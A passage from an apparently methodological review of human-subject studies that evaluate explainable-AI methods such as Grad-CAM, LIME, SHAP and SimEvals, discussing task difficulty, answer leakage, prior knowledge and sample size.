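The analysis covered 166 graduates in information or communication technology, each of whom saw one kind of map. For each of 12 kinds of object, they studied three photographs with maps, estimated how often the classifier was right about those objects, and predicted which of six more photographs it would get right.

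| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the maps (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Average error in class-wise accuracy estimates | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Wrong answers in failure prediction | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best on how many of seven metrics | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The ratings did not differ significantly among the three maps. Grad-CAM led to significantly better accuracy estimates than LIME or Guided Backpropagation. In failure prediction, it was significantly better than LIME (p < 0.01) but not Guided Backpropagation (p = 0.12).

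The two objective tasks, class-wise estimates and failure prediction, largely agree, including on Guided Backpropagation. The three methods rank in the same order on both, and the evidence that Grad-CAM does better than Guided Backpropagation is only a little weaker on one task than on the other.

Grad-CAM's lead may come from how the maps were displayed rather than from what they show about the classifier. Kares and colleagues overlaid the Grad-CAM maps on the photograph, while the LIME maps had only a faint version of it behind them and the Guided Backpropagation maps had none. The original photograph appeared above every map, but people with Grad-CAM didn't have to mentally match the map to it.

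Guided Backpropagation scored best on four of the seven metrics, though that count depends on which metrics the researchers chose. Deletion and Insertion are both meant to measure explanation correctness, but Guided Backpropagation was best on Deletion and Grad-CAM on Insertion. Deletion blacks out pixels in order of importance and tracks how far the classifier's confidence falls, while Insertion restores them to a blurred copy and tracks how far confidence rises.

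Kares and colleagues also checked whether people estimated accuracy better for classes whose maps scored well on the metrics. They ran 21 comparisons, one for each combination of metric and kind of map, and 12 were significant. Better metric scores were associated with better estimates in five of these and with worse estimates in seven.

These associations are probably less reliable than they look, because each kind of map had only 12 classes and the analysis accounted for differences between people but not between classes. If the classifier's accuracy on one class was hard to judge for some unrelated reason, participants would tend to make the same error, and any metric that happened to be unusual for that class would seem to matter. The study offers some evidence that high scores on some metrics make maps harder to understand, but stronger evidence that a researcher can't choose among these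 maps by metrics alone.

### Ratings before and after a test

People may rate their understanding highly because they haven't had to use it. In what psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth, people think they understand how something works until they try to explain it. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for this illusion in people who had studied SHAP explanations (*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, 2021).

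Participants explored a table of loan requests in which shading showed how much each detail raised or lowered the predicted risk of default. They could load new requests or enter their own. They then wrote an account of how the model worked, took an eight-question test, and saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. Forty people did this with a researcher present by video call, and 107 did it alone online.

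| Rating after | With a researcher | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an account of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing the results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Explanations raised the online group's ratings of their own understanding, but by the end both groups rated their understanding significantly lower than they had after exploring the explanations. The two groups answered an average of 2.85 and 2.66 questions correctly, compared with 1.86 for guessing.

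Writing an account significantly lowered the ratings only when a researcher was present. Taking the test didn't significantly lower them in either group. The online group's ratings fell only after they learned their scores, which could be a sensible response to a bad result rather than the loss of an illusion of understanding.

The rating scale and the test also covered different knowledge. Chromik and colleagues defined a rating of 4 as understanding the relative importance of the features, and the average ratings just before the test were 3.95 and 4.61. But the test had people predict the risk to within a band of 20 percentage points in six questions, and pick which of three requests had the highest or lowest risk in the other two. Someone can know which features matter most and still fail these questions. A question about feature importance would have been a fairer check of what people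 claimed to know. Even so, the study shows that a high rating is poor evidence that people can predict the model's output.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven types of explanation against giving none in a study of 286 people. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about imaginary people's preferences and decisions, with suggestions from a virtual assistant. Afterwards, they rated the explanations on 30 items, such as whether they could repeat the assistant's steps.

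Ratings averaged 177 out of a possible 210 for counterfactuals, 158 for no explanation and 145 for probability scores, which were rated significantly lower than every other type of explanation. Accuracy on the questions did not differ significantly between the groups. Across all participants, ratings and accuracy had a correlation of 0.15, so ratings accounted for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy.

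The disagreement here is between people's ratings and their own answers. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand and told participants that a different assistant was answering each question. Participants had no single model to learn about, so the study can't show whether those who rated an explanation highly understood a model better.

### Different abilities

Different tasks may need different information. Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, set out to predict which properties of an explanation would help with which task. Their explanations gave each feature a weight, and could have these properties:

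- Faithful: multiplying each feature's value by its weight and adding up the results comes close to reproducing the model's behaviour for similar inputs.
- Robust: the weights change little from one input to a similar one.
- Sparse: many of the weights are zero, so there is less to read.

Faithfulness and robustness can conflict. Suppose a loan model's score generally rises with income but dips slightly between $40,000 and $42,000. For an applicant earning $41,000, a faithful explanation would give income a negative weight, while a robust one would reflect the general upward trend. If a researcher asks how another $10,000 would change the score, only the robust explanation points to the right answer.

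The researchers first trained simple decision trees to do each task with each explanation, then tested the most promising combinations on people. The participants diagnosed or assessed imaginary aliens, so they couldn't rely on medical knowledge. The explanations appeared as advice from an "alien researcher". Participants studied ten examples and answered 30 test questions.

| Task | Best explanation in the simulation | Result with people |
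|---|---|---|
| Say whether the decision relied on a forbidden feature | Faithful | Faithful was significantly better than all the others |
| Counterfactual simulation | Robust | Robust was significantly better than sparse |
| Forward simulation | Faithful and sparse, about equally | Faithful was significantly better than sparse and robust combined |
| Forward simulation under time pressure | Sparse | No significant differences |

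Of the 17 differences the simulation predicted, seven were significant among people, and none was significant in the opposite direction. Among the best-scoring half of each group, 13 were significant. The second figure deserves less weight because the median group had ten people, so it rests on about five from each. Selecting people by score also reduces the variation within each group, so a standard test will produce too many significant results.

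The human results fit the idea that different tasks need different information, but the best explanation may have changed from task to task because the model changed. Each task used a different model, except for the two versions of forward simulation, which shared one. The researchers also chose many of the test questions because the expected explanation had helped the decision trees answer them. This is a reasonable way to test whether an effect can occur, but it provides little evidence of how common such effects are.

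The written strategies show that in counterfactual simulation, many people with robust explanations ignored them and worked out useful rules from the examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that the weights were easy to ignore because they never changed. If so, some of these people's high scores reflect what they learned from the examples rather than from the explanation.

The clearest sign that two tasks measure different abilities would be a reversal, such as one explanation being best for prediction and another best for editing. A more sensitive task can show a larger difference between explanations, but greater sensitivity can't reverse their order. The comparison should use the same model for both tasks, and both should leave room for scores to rise and fall. If the tasks measure different abilities, their scores should also be only weakly correlated among people who saw the same explanation.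 Each task needs enough questions to test this, because luck on a short test weakens any correlation.

### Screening explanations before a human study

A simulation can also help to separate what an explanation contains from what people do with it. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, introduced a method called SimEvals for this kind of screening:

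1. Collect what a participant would see in each question, such as a loan application and its SHAP scores.
2. Label each question with the right answer for the task, such as the model's output.
3. Train a machine-learning model, the "agent", to give those answers.
4. Test the agent on new questions, and repeat the process with each explanation.

If the agent does much better with one explanation than with another, that explanation contains more usable information for the task. Chen and colleagues tried this method on forward simulation, counterfactual reasoning and finding problems in a model. Rong and colleagues report that when people did much better with one of two explanations, the agent did too.

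Screening is most useful for ruling explanations out. If a well-trained agent can't find the answer in an explanation, people probably can't either, unless they have knowledge the agent lacks. Even if the agent succeeds, people may fail because they get tired, misread charts and can't study thousands of examples. Chen and Talwalkar therefore recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

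Evidence from real use is limited. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied SimEvals to fraud detection and found no significant difference between three explanation methods, as an earlier user study had. But the comparison had limited statistical power, and two studies can easily both find no difference if neither could have detected one. A stronger test would use explanations that clearly differ in how much they help people.

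SimEvals could also help explain disagreements. Suppose people do best with examples when they predict a model's outputs, but with cue words when they edit its inputs. A researcher could train one agent for each task. If the agents show the same pattern, the disagreement probably arises because the explanations contain different information. If both agents do best with cue words, it more likely arises from how people read or use the explanations.

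### Tasks that are too hard or too easy

When people do better with one explanation than another on an easy task, but nearly everyone fails a hard task with either explanation, the two tasks may only appear to disagree. The hard task may have been too difficult to show the benefit.

The difficulty of the task could explain part of what Kares and colleagues found. Their classifier is right on about three-quarters of the photographs in their collection. If the test photographs were typical, someone who always predicted that the classifier would be right would have been wrong about 25% of the time, while people with the best maps were wrong 37% of the time. With scores this poor, differences between the maps were unlikely to show.

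The opposite problem occurred in simulations by Nofshin and colleagues, where one model always used the forbidden feature. The right answer was therefore always "yes", and all the explanations did equally well.

If a task is too hard or too easy, scores in every group will cluster near chance or near the maximum. Adding a group that knows the model's actual rule and a group that gets no explanation would make the problem clearer. The task is too hard if the first group still does badly, and too easy if the second already does very well. In either case, changing the difficulty of the questions should reduce the disagreement between tasks. If the tasks rank the explanations in opposite orders, that reversal would need another cause.

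### Answers that the explanation gives away

An explanation that reveals the model's output can produce a high score for prediction without helping on any other task. This may affect the study by Nofshin and colleagues, who left the explanation on the screen during the test. They define a faithful explanation as one whose weights reproduce the model's output, so people can often get the right answer by multiplying each value by its weight and adding up the results. This helps explain why faithful explanations do well in forward simulation. People could also often spot the use of a forbidden feature by checking whether its weight was zero.

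This doesn't make the results wrong, since an employee who checks real decisions for forbidden features would also have the explanation in front of them. But the results measure reading and arithmetic, and they don't show that people could predict the model without seeing the weights.

When explanations leak the model's output, people score high while the explanation for the test item is on the screen and much lower on new items without one. They also score higher on items where a reader could name the output from the explanation alone. If they do well on those items but no better than the comparison group on the rest, the apparent disagreement between prediction and other tasks, such as editing, comes from the leak.

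The fall alone isn't enough, because taking the explanation away also makes people rely on memory, unless they can still see the explained examples.

### Prior knowledge of the subject

People can bring knowledge to one task that doesn't help them with another. For example, knowing how to recognise birds helps people predict a bird classifier's labels, but doesn't help them identify the features it uses. An explanation may then seem useless for prediction, because people were already doing well without it, but useful for identifying features.

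Knowledge of fat content can't fully explain the results of the food experiments. People who decided without the AI were right only 46% of the time on a yes-or-no question, so they knew little that would help. But people still needed to know that nuts and cream cheese are fatty to use the ingredient lists, and one think-aloud participant mentioned relying on their own experience with food.

If prior knowledge causes the tasks to disagree, people should do well on one of them before seeing any explanation, mainly on items where the model behaves as they expect. The disagreement should shrink or disappear on items where the model behaves unexpectedly. Researchers can also measure how much each person knows about the subject and check whether the effect of the explanation varies with that knowledge.

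Replacing familiar subjects with aliens or invented animals tests the effect of prior knowledge more directly. If two tasks give conflicting results for explanations of a bird classifier but consistent results when the birds are imaginary, prior knowledge is a likely cause. The invented version has to use the same kind of model and explanation, because changes to either could also explain the difference.

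### Small samples

Many of these studies were too small to establish a disagreement. In forward simulation, Nofshin and colleagues saw one cluster of people who scored nearly perfectly and another who seemed to be guessing. If half of a group scores 100% and the other half 50%, the standard deviation is 25 points. With ten people per group, the difference would then have to be about 32 points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The simulation's ten unconfirmed predictions could therefore include several real effects.

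When two tasks disagree by chance rather than for one of the other reasons, their intervals overlap widely, the interval for the difference between their effects includes zero, and the disagreement changes direction or disappears when researchers repeat the study. Chance is a less plausible explanation when the same disagreement keeps appearing, as in the food experiments.

Testing whether two tasks disagree takes more people than testing an explanation on one task. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a study needs about 72 people in total to detect a 10-point benefit on one task. To detect a 10-point difference between the benefits on two tasks, with separate people for each task, it needs about 288, split into four groups of 72.

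Giving both tasks to the same people can reduce this number considerably. If people's scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.5, about 72 participants would again be enough, half with the explanation and half without. Doing one task may change how people approach the other, so half of each group should do the tasks in the opposite order.
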